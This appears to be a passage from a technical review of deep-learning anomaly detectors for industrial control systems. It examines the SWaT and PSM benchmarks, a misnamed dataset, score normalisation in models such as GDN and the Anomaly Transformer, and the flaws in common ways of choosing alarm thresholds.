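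A PSM score is much weaker evidence about the physical process. A detector can notice the frozen level in the example tank only if it has learned how the level responds to the pump. PSM has no pump commands or water levels that could teach it this relationship. It also has no attacker who forges a reading to hide such a relationship.

PSM's anomalies may also be more obvious than a careful attack. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* found that in most of PSM's columns, many of the highest and lowest values occur during anomalies. Simple limits on single measurements might therefore catch many of these anomalies, but they wouldn't catch the forged level of 600 mm, which is an ordinary value for the tank. SWaT also has easy anomalies, which the same survey criticises.

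Sørbø and Ruocco recommend choosing test data whose signals, anomalies and labelling all resemble those of the intended use. PSM's signals and anomalies do not resemble a water plant's, and too little is known about its labelling to judge whether that does.

### The mistaken "Pump Sensor Monitoring" dataset

Some papers wrongly present PSM as industrial data. In *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective*, Tian, Jin and colleagues (2026) expand the name as "Pump Sensor Monitoring" and write that the data come from industrial pumps. But their table lists PSM's domain as "Server Machine" and gives 25 signals, 105,984 training rows, 26,497 validation rows and 87,841 test rows. The training and validation rows add up to 132,481, the size of eBay's training set, so this is the eBay dataset.

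The error is at least two years older. *TSLANet* (2024) uses the same wrong name, describes the same supposed pumps, and has the same contradiction in its table. The two descriptions are similar enough that the mistake probably spread from one paper to another.

The error is not universal. *GT-PSSM*, *MSCENet* and *COMET* correctly trace the data to eBay's servers. Two known cases show that the error has persisted, but not how common it is.

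*Deep Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* lists a separate industrial dataset called PUMP, with 44 signals and 220,302 time steps. The two parts of PSM together have 220,322 rows, almost the same number. The similar names and lengths could have led someone to confuse the two datasets, though there is no direct evidence of this. A reader can usually tell which one a paper used from its table of dataset sizes, since 25 signals and 87,841 test rows indicate the eBay data.

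The mistake matters most when researchers claim that a method works on industrial systems in general. Readers who believe the pump description will count SWaT and PSM as two independent industrial tests, although only SWaT comes from a plant.

A paper can describe PSM correctly and still test an industrial method mostly on non-industrial data. *Unsupervised Spatio-Temporal State Estimation for Fine-grained Adaptive Anomaly Diagnosis* (2024) presents a method for industrial cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machinery) and correctly attributes PSM to eBay. But only two of its six datasets, SWaT and a simulated petroleum-refining system, concern an industrial process. The other four come from servers and spacecraft, so good results on them add little evidence that the method works on industrial systems.

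### Why SWaT and PSM share a table

SWaT and PSM have appeared together since PSM's release. Abdulaal and colleagues tested their detector on public datasets as well as eBay's own, and their repository links to SWaT and to SMD, which contains recordings from another internet company's servers. Software collections later made it easy to use the datasets together. PaddleTS's *Supported Datasets* offers SMD, SWaT and PSM alongside two NASA spacecraft datasets, MSL and SMAP, under an introduction about industrial maintenance.

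Tian and colleagues use the same five datasets and follow the procedures of another collection, the Time Series Library. A shared collection saves work and makes it easier to compare models under the same conditions, but it also encourages researchers to treat the five datasets as equally relevant, whatever the detector is for.

Many papers then average the five scores. Tian and colleagues test TimeFT, their method for dividing a recording into pieces that a model can process, against nine other models. Four of the ten results show how the average can change the ranking (F1 in percent):

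| Model | SWaT | PSM | Average of all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeFT | 93.65 | 96.68 | 86.12 |
| EntroPE | 93.10 | 97.28 | 85.38 |
| TimesNet | 93.02 | 97.34 | 85.24 |
| LightTS | 93.33 | 97.15 | 84.23 |

TimeFT has the best average and the best SWaT score, but only the fifth-best PSM score. LightTS comes second on SWaT but fifth on average, mainly because it does poorly on the Mars rover data in MSL. An engineer choosing a runner-up by average score would pick EntroPE, although LightTS did slightly better on SWaT, the only plant in the test.

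The average also doesn't show which datasets produce a lead. TimeFT's five scores add up to 3.72 points more than EntroPE's. SMAP, which comes from a satellite, contributes 2.00 of those points and SWaT only 0.55, while PSM reduces the lead by 0.60. More than half of TimeFT's net lead therefore comes from data unrelated to industrial plants.

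## How deep models turn sensor readings into anomaly scores

A detector scales the historian's readings, cuts them into windows and passes each window through a neural network. It then turns the network's errors into one number per time step. Papers mostly describe the network, but the steps before and after it can matter as much.

### From a window of readings to one score

Signals come in different units, so the detector first rescales them. Sarfraz and colleagues map each signal's lowest and highest training values to 0 and 1 and apply the same limits to the test data:

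scaled = (reading − training minimum) / (training maximum − training minimum)

Test readings can fall outside this range. For example, the lowest test reading from SWaT's conductivity sensor AIT-201 becomes about −4. A signal that never changes in training makes the denominator zero, so it needs a separate rule.

The network then receives a short run of rows. The Graph Deviation Network (GDN), a widely used detector from Deng and Hooi's *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), predicts each row from the five before it. Deng and Hooi first reduced SWaT to one row every ten seconds, so GDN looks back 50 seconds. Many other detectors split the recording into separate blocks of about 100 rows and score all the rows in a block together. The first row of a 100-row block gets its score only when the block is complete, 99 seconds later on SWaT and 99 minutes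 later on PSM.

GDN's remaining steps are typical. For each signal *i* it takes the size of the residual, error_i(*t*), subtracts the median error of that signal and divides by the interquartile range (IQR), the spread of the middle half of the errors. The largest result becomes the score for that moment:

a_i(*t*) = (error_i(*t*) − median_i) / IQR_i

score(*t*) = largest a_i(*t*) over all signals

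Suppose the example tank has sensors for level, inflow and pump pressure, and an attacker slightly lowers the reported inflow.

| Signal | Observed | Expected | Error | Median error | IQR | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (mm) | 645 | 651 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Inflow (m³/h) | 2.10 | 2.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 7.0 |
| Pressure (bar) | 1.52 | 1.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

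The level has by far the largest raw error, but only because its unit is small. After normalisation, the inflow has the largest error, and the score is 7.0.

A mean would give 2.8 here, but a single large error affects it less as the number of signals grows. In a plant with 51 signals, 50 of them at 0.5 and one at 7, the mean is 0.63, barely above the 0.5 of an ordinary moment. The maximum would catch that error, but it also lets one noisy sensor raise an alarm by itself. As a compromise, *CAAD* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) averages the highest tenth of the normalised errors, which is six signals on SWaT and would give a score of 1.6 in this example.

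The last step is to smooth the scores. Deng and Hooi use a moving average because abrupt but normal changes, which a model seldom predicts exactly, cause short spikes in the error. With a three-step average and a threshold of 4, a single score of 7 among scores of 1 gives an average of 3 and no alarm. If an attack holds the score at 7, the average rises to 3, then 5, then 7, so the alarm starts one step late. It also ends one step late, which adds a false positive.

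### Changing only the normalisation

Sarfraz and colleagues tested how much normalising the errors matters. They reported point-wise F1 scores on SWaT for models including GDN, a transformer called TranAD, a small network that combines a graph layer with a recurrent one, and a linear method based on principal component analysis (PCA).

| Detector | No normalisation | Mean and standard deviation | Median and IQR |
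|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.767 | 0.685 | 0.810 |
| TranAD | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.799 |
| Graph and recurrent layer | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| PCA | 0.802 | 0.833 | 0.756 |

GDN's score changes by 0.125 with no change to the network. The choice of threshold does not explain the difference, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises all thresholds, changes even more, from 0.473 to 0.762.

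No single normalization suits every detector. GDN beats PCA by 0.054 with median and IQR but loses by 0.148 with mean and standard deviation. In their main comparison, Sarfraz and colleagues give each method the variant that scored best for it. This treats the methods alike, but it uses test results to choose the variant, which an operator couldn't do.

The difference arises partly because a few large errors can inflate a standard deviation. If five errors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 35, so subtracting the mean from 90 and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score of only 2. Using the median of 3 and the IQR of 2 instead gives 43.5. Median and IQR keep a rare large error visible, but they can also exaggerate harmless ones. If the model nearly always predicts a pump's state correctly, the IQR of its errors is close to zero, and a trivial error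 produces an enormous score. Wang and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which at least prevents division by zero.

The scores also depend on which recording supplies these statistics. Wang and colleagues compute theirs from normal training data. Deng and Hooi write only that they take the median and IQR "across time ticks". If those ticks come from the test recording, every score depends partly on later readings, so anyone who reproduces GDN should check this in the code.

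### Reconstruction and forecasting

A reconstruction model learns to rebuild the window of readings it receives. The classic example, the autoencoder, rebuilds the window from a compressed version. In the tank, level, inflow and pump state normally move together, so a few numbers can describe them. A level that stays frozen while the pump runs breaks this pattern, so the rebuilt window should differ from the recorded one.

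A powerful network may learn to copy whatever it receives, so that it reconstructs anomalies along with normal data and the reconstruction error stays small. Zhang, Zheng and Hu (2026) call this over-generalisation in *POST*. Training on normal data alone can't rule it out, because such training never penalises the network for reconstructing an attack.

A forecasting model predicts the next row from earlier rows, so it can't just copy its input. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM and the GRU, process the rows one at a time and update a summary of the earlier ones as they go. Convolutional networks slide small filters along the window, and each filter responds to a short pattern such as a steady rise. Deng and Hooi favour forecasting because an operator can compare each sensor's expected and observed values.

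But forged readings soon become part of the forecaster's input. In the first second of the frozen-level attack, the error is 52 mm. Five seconds later, a five-row window contains only the forged 600 mm reading. If the tank normally rises by 0.5 mm per second, the model may now predict 600.5 mm, which gives an error of 0.5 mm. With one row every ten seconds, as in GDN, the expected rise would be 5 mm, which is easier to distinguish from noise.

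### Graph models and GDN

An ordinary neural network can use any combination of signals, but it doesn't explicitly represent which sensors depend on which. In a graph model, each sensor is a node, and an edge means that the model uses one sensor to predict another.

Engineers can draw the edges by hand. *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) connects two SWaT sensors if they measure similar properties or belong to the same stage of the plant. GDN learns the edges instead. It gives every sensor a list of numbers, called an embedding, which starts at random and changes during training. It then measures how similar the embeddings *v* of two sensors are:

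similarity(*i*, *j*) = (v_i · v_j) / (|v_i| |v_j|)

For each sensor, GDN keeps only the most similar other sensors as neighbours (15 of a possible 50 on SWaT). It forecasts the sensor's reading by combining recent readings from that sensor and its neighbours, with weights that depend on the embeddings and the current readings. An engineer who knows that some sensors can't affect each other can exclude those pairs beforehand.

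Deng and Hooi removed one part at a time to see what each contributes. Such a test is called an ablation.

| Version of GDN on SWaT | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Every sensor connected to every other | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| No embeddings in the weights | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Equal weights for all neighbours | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Replacing the learned weights with equal weights causes the largest loss, nearly all of it in precision. Recall stays close to 0.66 in every version, which is the ten-hour event's share of SWaT's anomalous time. The ablation is therefore good evidence that learned weights prevent false alarms, but it does not show that they help find the shorter attacks.

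In one case from the neighbouring WADI testbed, an attacker forged a flow sensor's readings but kept them within their normal range, so a simple limit would have missed them. GDN had learned that the flow and the state of a nearby valve rise together. When the forged flow rose, GDN predicted that the valve signal would rise too, but it didn't. The valve therefore had the highest error, and the forged flow sensor was among its most heavily weighted neighbours in the graph. Operators can use the sensor with the highest error as a place to start looking, but it may not be the one that was attacked.

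### Attention over time

*Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* places recurrent, convolutional and graph networks in an earlier generation of lightweight models, followed by larger models such as transformers and diffusion models. Detectors based on large language models have been the fastest-growing group since 2024. Transformers remain central to work on SWaT and PSM, and newer designs also use them as components.

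A transformer compares every time step in a window with every other. For each step it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of step *i* and the key of step *j* determine how much *i* draws on *j*:

match(*i*, *j*) = (query_i · key_j) / √d

weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(match(*i*, *j*)) / sum of exp(match(*i*, *k*)) over all steps *k*

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The second formula is a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, matches of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for step *i* is the weighted average of all the values, using these weights.

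If a tank fills and empties every 20 minutes, the model can relate a step in one cycle directly to the same point in the previous cycle, provided the window is long enough. But doubling the window from 100 to 200 steps quadruples the number of weights the model must compute, from 10,000 to 40,000.

### The Anomaly Transformer

*Anomaly Transformer* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses attention weights as evidence of an anomaly. Normal patterns recur, so a normal time step should be related to others throughout the window. Anomalies are rare, so an anomalous step should resemble few steps other than those right next to it.

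The model describes each step with two sets of weights over the 100 steps of the window. The series association *S* is the ordinary attention. The prior association *P* is a bell curve centred on the step itself, which represents attention to neighbours only. Its width, σ, is learned and can differ from step to step:

P(*i*, *j*) ∝ exp(−(*j* − *i*)² / 2σ_i²)

The association discrepancy measures how far apart the two are. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, in both directions, and averages the result over the model's three layers. For one layer it equals:

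discrepancy(*i*) = sum over *j* of (P(*i*, *j*) − S(*i*, *j*)) × ln(P(*i*, *j*) / S(*i*, *j*))

This scheme treats a small discrepancy between a step's learned attention and its prior as suspicious. For example, the middle step of a three-step window might have a prior of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). If its learned attention is (0.15, 0.7, 0.15), the discrepancy is 0.05. If the attention is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the discrepancy is 1.66.

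Training tries to widen the gap between normal and anomalous steps. Simply rewarding a large discrepancy would fail, because the model could shrink the bell curves to almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore alternate between two phases, each with its own loss (the quantity that training reduces):

- In the minimise phase, the attention stays fixed and the bell curves move towards it. The loss is reconstruction error + λ × discrepancy.
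- In the maximise phase, the bell curves stay fixed and the attention moves away from them. The loss is reconstruction error − λ × discrepancy.

The constant λ, set to 3, balances the two terms. The second phase pushes the model to reconstruct every time step from distant steps. This should be harder for an anomaly, because few distant steps resemble it, so the model's attention should stay on nearer steps.

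The measured attention weights support part of this account. After ordinary training on PSM, anomalous and normal steps give almost the same weight to adjacent steps, 1.02% and 0.99%. After two-phase training, anomalous steps give them 0.29% and normal steps 0.11%. If these are averages per step, both are well below the 1% that evenly spread attention would give, so anomalous steps don't concentrate on adjacent steps, even though they give them more weight than normal steps do.

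The final score multiplies two quantities for each step:

score(*i*) = softmax(−discrepancy)(*i*) × squared reconstruction error(*i*)

### What the softmax does to the alarms

This softmax runs over the 100 steps of a window, so the weights in every window add up to 1, whether or not it contains an attack, and one step can gain weight only if others lose it. A step whose discrepancy is 5 below that of each of the other 99 gets 60% of the weight, and one that is 10 below gets more than 99%.

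A window in the middle of the ten-hour SWaT attack has the same average weight as a normal window, 0.01, so only the reconstruction error, not the discrepancy, can mark a whole window as suspicious.

The same rule can single out a step even in a normal window. Xu and colleagues list how many scores on the validation data fall into a separate high group. Dividing that count by the number of 100-step windows gives the average number of high scores per window.

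| Dataset | Validation rows | High scores | High scores per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSM | 26,497 | 269 | 1.02 |
| MSL | 11,664 | 119 | 1.02 |
| SMAP | 27,037 | 305 | 1.13 |
| SMD | 141,681 | 754 | 0.53 |
| SWaT | 99,000 | 134 | 0.14 |

On PSM, only five scores lie between the low group and the high one, most likely because the softmax gives nearly all the weight to about one step per window. These averages don't show where the high scores fall, but Zhang and colleagues observed that the attention in such models sometimes peaks at fixed positions regardless of the input. If that happens here, the detector would raise alarms at regular intervals. The SWaT figures fit this pattern much less well.

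An alarm every 100 steps flags only 1% of normal time, yet it lands at least once in every event of 100 steps or more. With point adjustment, where one hit is enough, such a detector would appear to find all of these events. Xu and colleagues use point adjustment for all their F1 scores, including those in their ablation (in percent):

| What forms the score | SWaT | PSM |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of a plain transformer | 74.56 | 78.43 |
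| Reconstruction error of the Anomaly Transformer | 81.53 | 80.40 |
| Softmax of the discrepancy alone | 93.21 | 95.47 |
| Sum of the two | 83.14 | 97.61 |
| Product of the two | 94.07 | 97.89 |

Xu and colleagues take the jump after the second row as evidence for the discrepancy. But every score below that row also includes the softmax, which the reconstruction scores lack. The gain could come from better detection, from alarms spread more evenly over the recording, or both. A fair control would keep the softmax and replace the discrepancy with arbitrary numbers.

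The score may produce more than isolated alarms at some thresholds. Sarfraz and colleagues obtained a point-wise F1 of 0.765 for the Anomaly Transformer on SWaT, using the threshold that worked best on the test labels. That is far below 0.94, but a detector that flags only one step in a hundred could not reach 0.765.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Later detectors build on association discrepancy. *Mamba Adaptive Anomaly Transformer with association discrepancy for time series* (2025) combines it with Mamba, a type of network whose computation grows only in proportion to window length. POST, by Zhang and colleagues, extends association discrepancy from time steps to sensors.

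POST learns a table of how strongly each sensor normally relates to every other sensor and uses it as the prior. It compares this table with the attention between sensors in the current window and trains the two against each other in alternating phases. It also penalizes different windows for producing the same attention pattern, to prevent the fixed peaks. In an ablation of how the table is kept sparse, Zhang and colleagues found that their special update rule gave "incremental but stable" improvements over an ordinary penalty, so the rule is a refinement and not the source of the method's results.

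On SWaT and PSM, POST uses the comparison between sensors in training but not in the anomaly score. It scores both datasets with the Anomaly Transformer's formula, using windows of 150 steps on SWaT and 200 on PSM, and evaluates the results with point-adjusted F1. The score includes the sensor term only on SMD+, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with labels for individual sensors. They avoid a softmax across sensors there because, when several sensors are anomalous at once, a high weight on one lowers the weights on the others and can mask them. Time steps in a long attack can mask each other in the same way, but POST keeps the softmax over time.

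CAAD, by Wang and colleagues, returns to forecasting. One transformer reads the detailed recording, another reads a coarser version of it, and training aligns their internal summaries so that brief noise matters less. CAAD then computes two scores. One is the average of the top tenth of forecasting errors. The other is based on how strongly each forecast would change if an input changed slightly:

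G(*i*, *j*) = sum over past steps τ of |∂forecast_j / ∂input_i(τ)|

In the tank, the forecast level should depend on the inflow. If this dependence disappears, CAAD can treat that as a warning even when the forecasting error is small. Wang and colleagues describe these relationships as Granger-causal, meaning that one signal helps predict another. The relationships show what the model relies on, which isn't necessarily what drives the plant. Wang and colleagues report robust results over a range of values for the number of errors to average.

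Boudaghi, Nemati and Zare (2026), in *FirstDiff*, use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, they add random noise to a normal window, and a transformer learns to predict the noise:

noisy window = √ᾱ × window + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

The number ᾱ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. Earlier diffusion detectors remove the noise in many small steps and compare the result with the original window. FirstDiff stops after the first of 100 steps and checks whether the predicted noise looks as it does for normal data. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, where *z* is the predicted noise for one time step, *μ* its normal average and *Σ* the table of how its components normally vary together:

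score = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

This distance accounts for correlations between components, unlike an ordinary distance. If two components normally rise together, a moment when one rises and the other falls gets a high score, even if neither value is extreme. Stopping early also cuts the time per SWaT window from 101 to 1.2 milliseconds.

The ablation compares several scores from the same diffusion approach (F1 in percent):

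| What forms the score | SWaT | PSM |
|---|---|---|
| Error after all 100 steps | 89.47 | 96.36 |
| Predicted noise, Mahalanobis distance | 96.66 | 97.26 |
| Predicted noise, cosine distance | 93.79 | 98.30 |
| Error in the predicted noise, cosine distance | 66.86 | 90.61 |

Changing only how the anomaly score is computed shifts F1 on SWaT by almost 30 points. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, works best on PSM but not on SWaT.

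These F1 scores are almost certainly point-adjusted. Boudaghi and colleagues report 98% recall on SWaT, but they also report that FirstDiff first flags an event 110 seconds after it starts, on average. Over 35 events, that adds up to about 3,850 missed seconds, or 7% of the anomalous time, so second-by-second recall could be at most 93%.

The delays would also be longer in live use. On PSM the average is 26 minutes, but the test cuts the recording into separate blocks of 96 minutes, and the detector needs a complete block before it can score any row in it. An event that starts at a random point in a block would wait 48 minutes on average for the block to end. Running the detector every minute on the latest 96 rows would remove most of this wait and take little computation, at about a millisecond per window. But each row would then get its score from a different window, so F1 and the delay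 would have to be measured again.

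## Choosing the alarm threshold

A detector raises an alarm only if the anomaly score exceeds a threshold. Researchers use several rules to choose that threshold. Each rule needs different information, and an operator has only some of it.

### One list of scores, six thresholds

Suppose the example tank's detector gives these 20 scores on held-out normal data, a stretch of normal operation that the model did not train on:

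3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 24

It then scores 20 moments of a test recording, five of them during attacks:

- Attack: 9, 22, 31, 42, 60
- Normal: 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 26, 34

| Rule | What it needs | Alarm above | TP | FP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 on the test recording | All test scores and labels | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0.73 |
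| Highest 25% of test scores | All test scores and the true share of anomalies | 22 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Highest 10% of test scores | All test scores and a guessed share | 34 | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Highest 10% of held-out and test scores together | Both sets of scores and a guessed share | 26 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 95th percentile of held-out scores | Normal data | 20 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Alarm budget of 10% | Normal data and the operators' limit | 17 | 4 | 4 | 0.62 |

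Only the last two rules would work in a control room, because the others need test scores that don't exist yet when the first alarm is due. The 95th percentile is a conventional choice, whereas an alarm budget bases the percentage on how many false alarms operators can handle, here two in every 20 normal decisions.

Both rules produce more false alarms than intended. The 95th percentile should flag 5% of normal moments but flags 3 of 15, or 20%. The rule with a 10% false-alarm budget flags 27%. Both thresholds were set on the held-out data, so they can't account for the somewhat higher normal scores in the test recording.

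### The best threshold in hindsight

The first rule tries every threshold and keeps the one with the highest F1. A researcher needs the label of every test moment to find the value 21. Operators learn the labels only by investigating afterwards, if they learn them at all.

Garg and colleagues use this threshold to set an upper limit on what any fixed threshold could achieve, and call it "not applicable in practice". Sarfraz and colleagues say they are "not content" with it but use it to match earlier papers. *The Threshold Paradox*, by Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026), argues that calibrating on the test set biases results in computer vision.

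It is reasonable to compare detectors at their best thresholds, since none then loses merely because a rule of thumb suited it badly. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) recommends this as the fair basis for comparison. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *DQE*, object that every model gets a different threshold on every dataset, so a slight change in the selection procedure can alter the results. The best F1 is useful for comparing detectors, but it is a poor predictor of performance in use.

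The best F1 can never fall below that of an alarm that is always on, about 0.22 on SWaT, because the candidate thresholds include one low enough to flag everything. In Sarfraz and colleagues' results, a published method called MERLIN has a point-wise F1 of 0.217 on SWaT, so its best threshold may have flagged nearly the whole recording.

*ContraLog* (2026), a detector for computer log files, shows how a fixed rule can set the threshold too low. It uses the 95th percentile of normal training scores on three datasets, but the test labels show that the best percentiles would have been 96.10, 96.70 and 97.86. On the third dataset, the fixed rule flags 5% of normal training data, while the best threshold would flag 2.14%.

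A plant with records of past incidents could use them to choose its threshold. *NV-Tesseract-AD* (2026) picks the value with the highest F1 on held-out validation data and never uses test data to choose it. This is fair, but it needs labelled anomalies, and the result depends on how common they are in the validation data. If anomalies are much rarer in operation, a threshold that balanced precision and recall during validation will be too low.

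### Anomaly ratios and the Anomaly Transformer's code

The rules in rows two to four of the table flag a share of the scores equal to the assumed share of anomalies, often called the anomaly ratio. According to *PhaseNet++*, the Anomaly Transformer's published results use a ratio fixed in advance. The choice of scores used to compute the percentile is important.

Code derived from the model uses test data as well as training data to set the threshold. An adaptation for computer-system monitoring by zhaoyanjun (2022) combines the training and test scores and takes the percentile at 100 minus the ratio. The published function wouldn't run because it uses two variables it never defines, but the intended rule is clear. The working version in the PaddleTS library also passes both training and test data to the function that computes the threshold.

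In the discussion *Caution* (subeom527, 2024) on the model's official code repository, the user cooma04 reports that the validation set is identical to the test set for every dataset except SMD, contrary to the paper's description. The user also objects that test labels help to set the threshold. The derived code doesn't directly support that objection, since it computes the percentile from scores alone, but labels could still influence the result if a researcher chose the ratio after looking at them.

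cooma04 also names TimesNet, by some of the same authors, as a model that follows the same evaluation. TimesNet is part of the Time Series Library, the collection whose procedures Tian and colleagues followed for their SWaT and PSM results. Test scores therefore probably enter the threshold in many of the library's results too. Anyone using its code can check by looking for the line that joins training and test scores just before the percentile.

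Including the test scores when setting the threshold affects the result even if no labels are used. In the invented example, a limit of 10% on held-out data gives four false positives. The same limit over both lists gives one, because the high test scores raise the threshold from 17 to 26. Using both lists also fixes the total number of alarms in advance. If normal behaviour changed after training and every score rose, an operator with a fixed threshold would get many false alarms, but the benchmark result would barely show it.

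A ratio far below the true share of anomalies has another effect. PaddleTS uses 1% by default. PSM has 220,322 rows in its two parts, of which about 24,400 are labelled anomalous:

number of alarms = 1% × 220,322 = 2,203

highest possible recall = 2,203 / 24,400 = 0.09

highest possible point-wise F1 = (2 × 2,203) / (2,203 + 24,400) = 0.17

When the threshold is set to flag a fixed ratio of time points, and that ratio is far below the share that are anomalous, even a perfect detector would have an F1 score well below the 0.43 of an always-on alarm on PSM. Published F1 scores above 0.95 on PSM are possible with such a ratio only because of point adjustment, which counts every point in an anomalous event as detected if the detector flags any one of them.

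*VUS* (2025), a paper on accuracy measures, points out that thresholds set from the mean and standard deviation of the test scores also depend on the share of anomalies. Suppose every normal moment scores 1, every anomalous moment scores 11, and the threshold is the mean plus one standard deviation. The threshold is 3 + 4 = 7 with 20% anomalies and 1.5 + 2.2 = 3.7 with 5%, although the detector gives normal and anomalous moments the same scores in both cases.

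### What AUPRC avoids and what it hides

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises all thresholds, so nobody has to pick one. A common way to calculate it lowers the threshold one score at a time and adds up the precision *P* at each step, weighted by the gain in recall *R*:

AUPRC = sum over *k* of (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k

Recall rises only when the threshold passes an attack score. In the invented test recording that happens at the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 6th and 15th highest scores, and each attack adds one fifth to recall:

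AUPRC = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6 + 5/15) / 5 = 0.75

*A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* describes measures that don't depend on a single threshold as more informative than results at a guessed threshold when the share of anomalies is unknown. Sarfraz and colleagues report AUPRC alongside F1 because they think it gives a more realistic idea of performance when the threshold has to be estimated. A lucky choice of threshold is less likely to inflate AUPRC than F1.

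AUPRC depends on the share of anomalies in the dataset. Random scores get an AUPRC roughly equal to that share, 0.12 on SWaT and 0.28 on PSM, so AUPRC values from different datasets aren't comparable.

SWaT's ten-hour event distorts AUPRC too. A detector that gave its highest scores to that event and random scores to everything else would have an AUPRC of about 0.74. Its precision would stay at 1 until recall reached 0.657, adding 0.657 to the area, then fall towards 0.12 as the threshold dropped, adding about 0.087. The four detectors in Sarfraz and colleagues' normalisation test reach between 0.744 and 0.792 with their best variants. They may well find more than one event, but their AUPRC doesn't prove it.

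AUPRC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. Blakely (2026) raises this objection in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* and prefers detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

Li and colleagues found that AUPRC also doesn't show how precisely the threshold must be set. They compared two detectors with scores between 0 and 1. The first worked only with thresholds between 0.994 and 1, while the second worked with any threshold between 0.223 and 1. The first had the higher AUPRC, but an engineer who has to set the threshold before seeing any attacks would have good reason to prefer the second.

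### Thresholds from normal data

GDN, the graph detector, uses the highest score on its validation data as the threshold. In the invented example this would be 24, which gives three true and two false positives. This rule keeps false alarms rare if normal behaviour stays the same, but a single odd second in the validation data can raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss attacks. *PhaseNet++* uses the 99th percentile of the scores on 1,387 validation windows. About 14 windows lie above that threshold, so one unusual window affects it less.

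Neither rule helps if normal behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues scored the stored residuals of five detectors on SWaT with a version of the Mahalanobis distance. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on normal training data, which should flag about 1% of normal time. On the test recording, four detectors, including GDN, flagged between 78% and 80% of normal time. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process automatically from normal data, flagged 1.3%.

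Three of the four detectors still ranked attacks fairly well. GDN gave a randomly chosen attack moment a higher score than a randomly chosen normal moment 81% of the time. The figure was 85% for FuSAGNet, another graph model, and 84% for NSIBF, which combines a neural model of the system with Bayesian filtering. For TranAD it was only 43%, worse than chance. This probability is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), another summary over all thresholds. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed threshold doesn't change it.

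Suppose a change in the plant adds 20 to every test score in the invented example. The order stays the same, so the AUPRC is still 0.75 and the best F1 is still 0.73. But the lowest test score is now 25, so the threshold of 20 from the held-out data flags all 20 moments.

The problem can also appear without such a large shift. Shi and colleagues applied two scoring rules to the same GDN residuals on HAI, a dataset from another industrial testbed, and set both thresholds at the 99.5th percentile of normal data.

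| Scoring rule | AUC | Intended false-positive rate | Actual false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis-type distance | 0.890 | 0.5% | 2.19% | 72.1% |
| GDN-style score | 0.842 | 0.5% | 0.51% | 38.4% |

The rule with the better ranking exceeded its false-positive limit by a factor of four, producing about 860 false positives instead of 196 on the 39,236 normal time steps in this test. It also caught nearly twice as much attack time, so it may still be the better rule, but the two recall figures aren't comparable until both run at the same actual false-positive rate.

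One remedy is to recalculate the threshold from recent scores. When Shi and colleagues did this on SWaT, NSIBF's false-positive rate fell to 3.3%, with a recall of 71%. GDN's false-positive rate fell only to 10.4%, with a recall of 16%. A moving threshold can miss the later part of a long attack, such as the ten-hour one in SWaT, because the attack's own scores fill the recent window and start to look normal.

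### Estimating very rare scores

Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms rare takes a lot of normal data. Suppose a detector scores the data once a second and should flag only one normal second a day, or one in 86,400. Ten days of held-out data would contain only about ten scores above the right threshold. SWaT's whole normal recording is shorter than six days, and most of it is used for training.

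Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate thresholds beyond the range of the data. *TranAD* (2022) uses it to set the threshold for each signal's score. The method first picks a fairly high level *u* and looks only at how far scores exceed it. For many kinds of data, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves with a scale σ and a shape γ. A larger γ means that extreme values are more common. If *N* of *n* scores exceed *u*, the threshold that a normal score should exceed with probability *q* is:

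threshold = u + (σ / γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1)

For example, 200 of 10,000 normal scores might exceed a level of 10, with σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. For *q* = 1 in 10,000:

threshold = 10 + 20 × (0.005^(−0.1) − 1) = 24

With γ = 0.3, the threshold would be 36. The threshold is sensitive to the shape of the tail, which is estimated from only the 200 highest scores. The usual fit also treats these scores as independent, but scores one second apart are nearly the same, so the 200 may come from only a handful of separate disturbances.

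Setting a separate threshold for each signal increases the chance that at least one gives a false positive. If each of 51 signals had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and they erred independently, at least one would exceed its threshold in about 5% of normal seconds (1 − 0.999^51).

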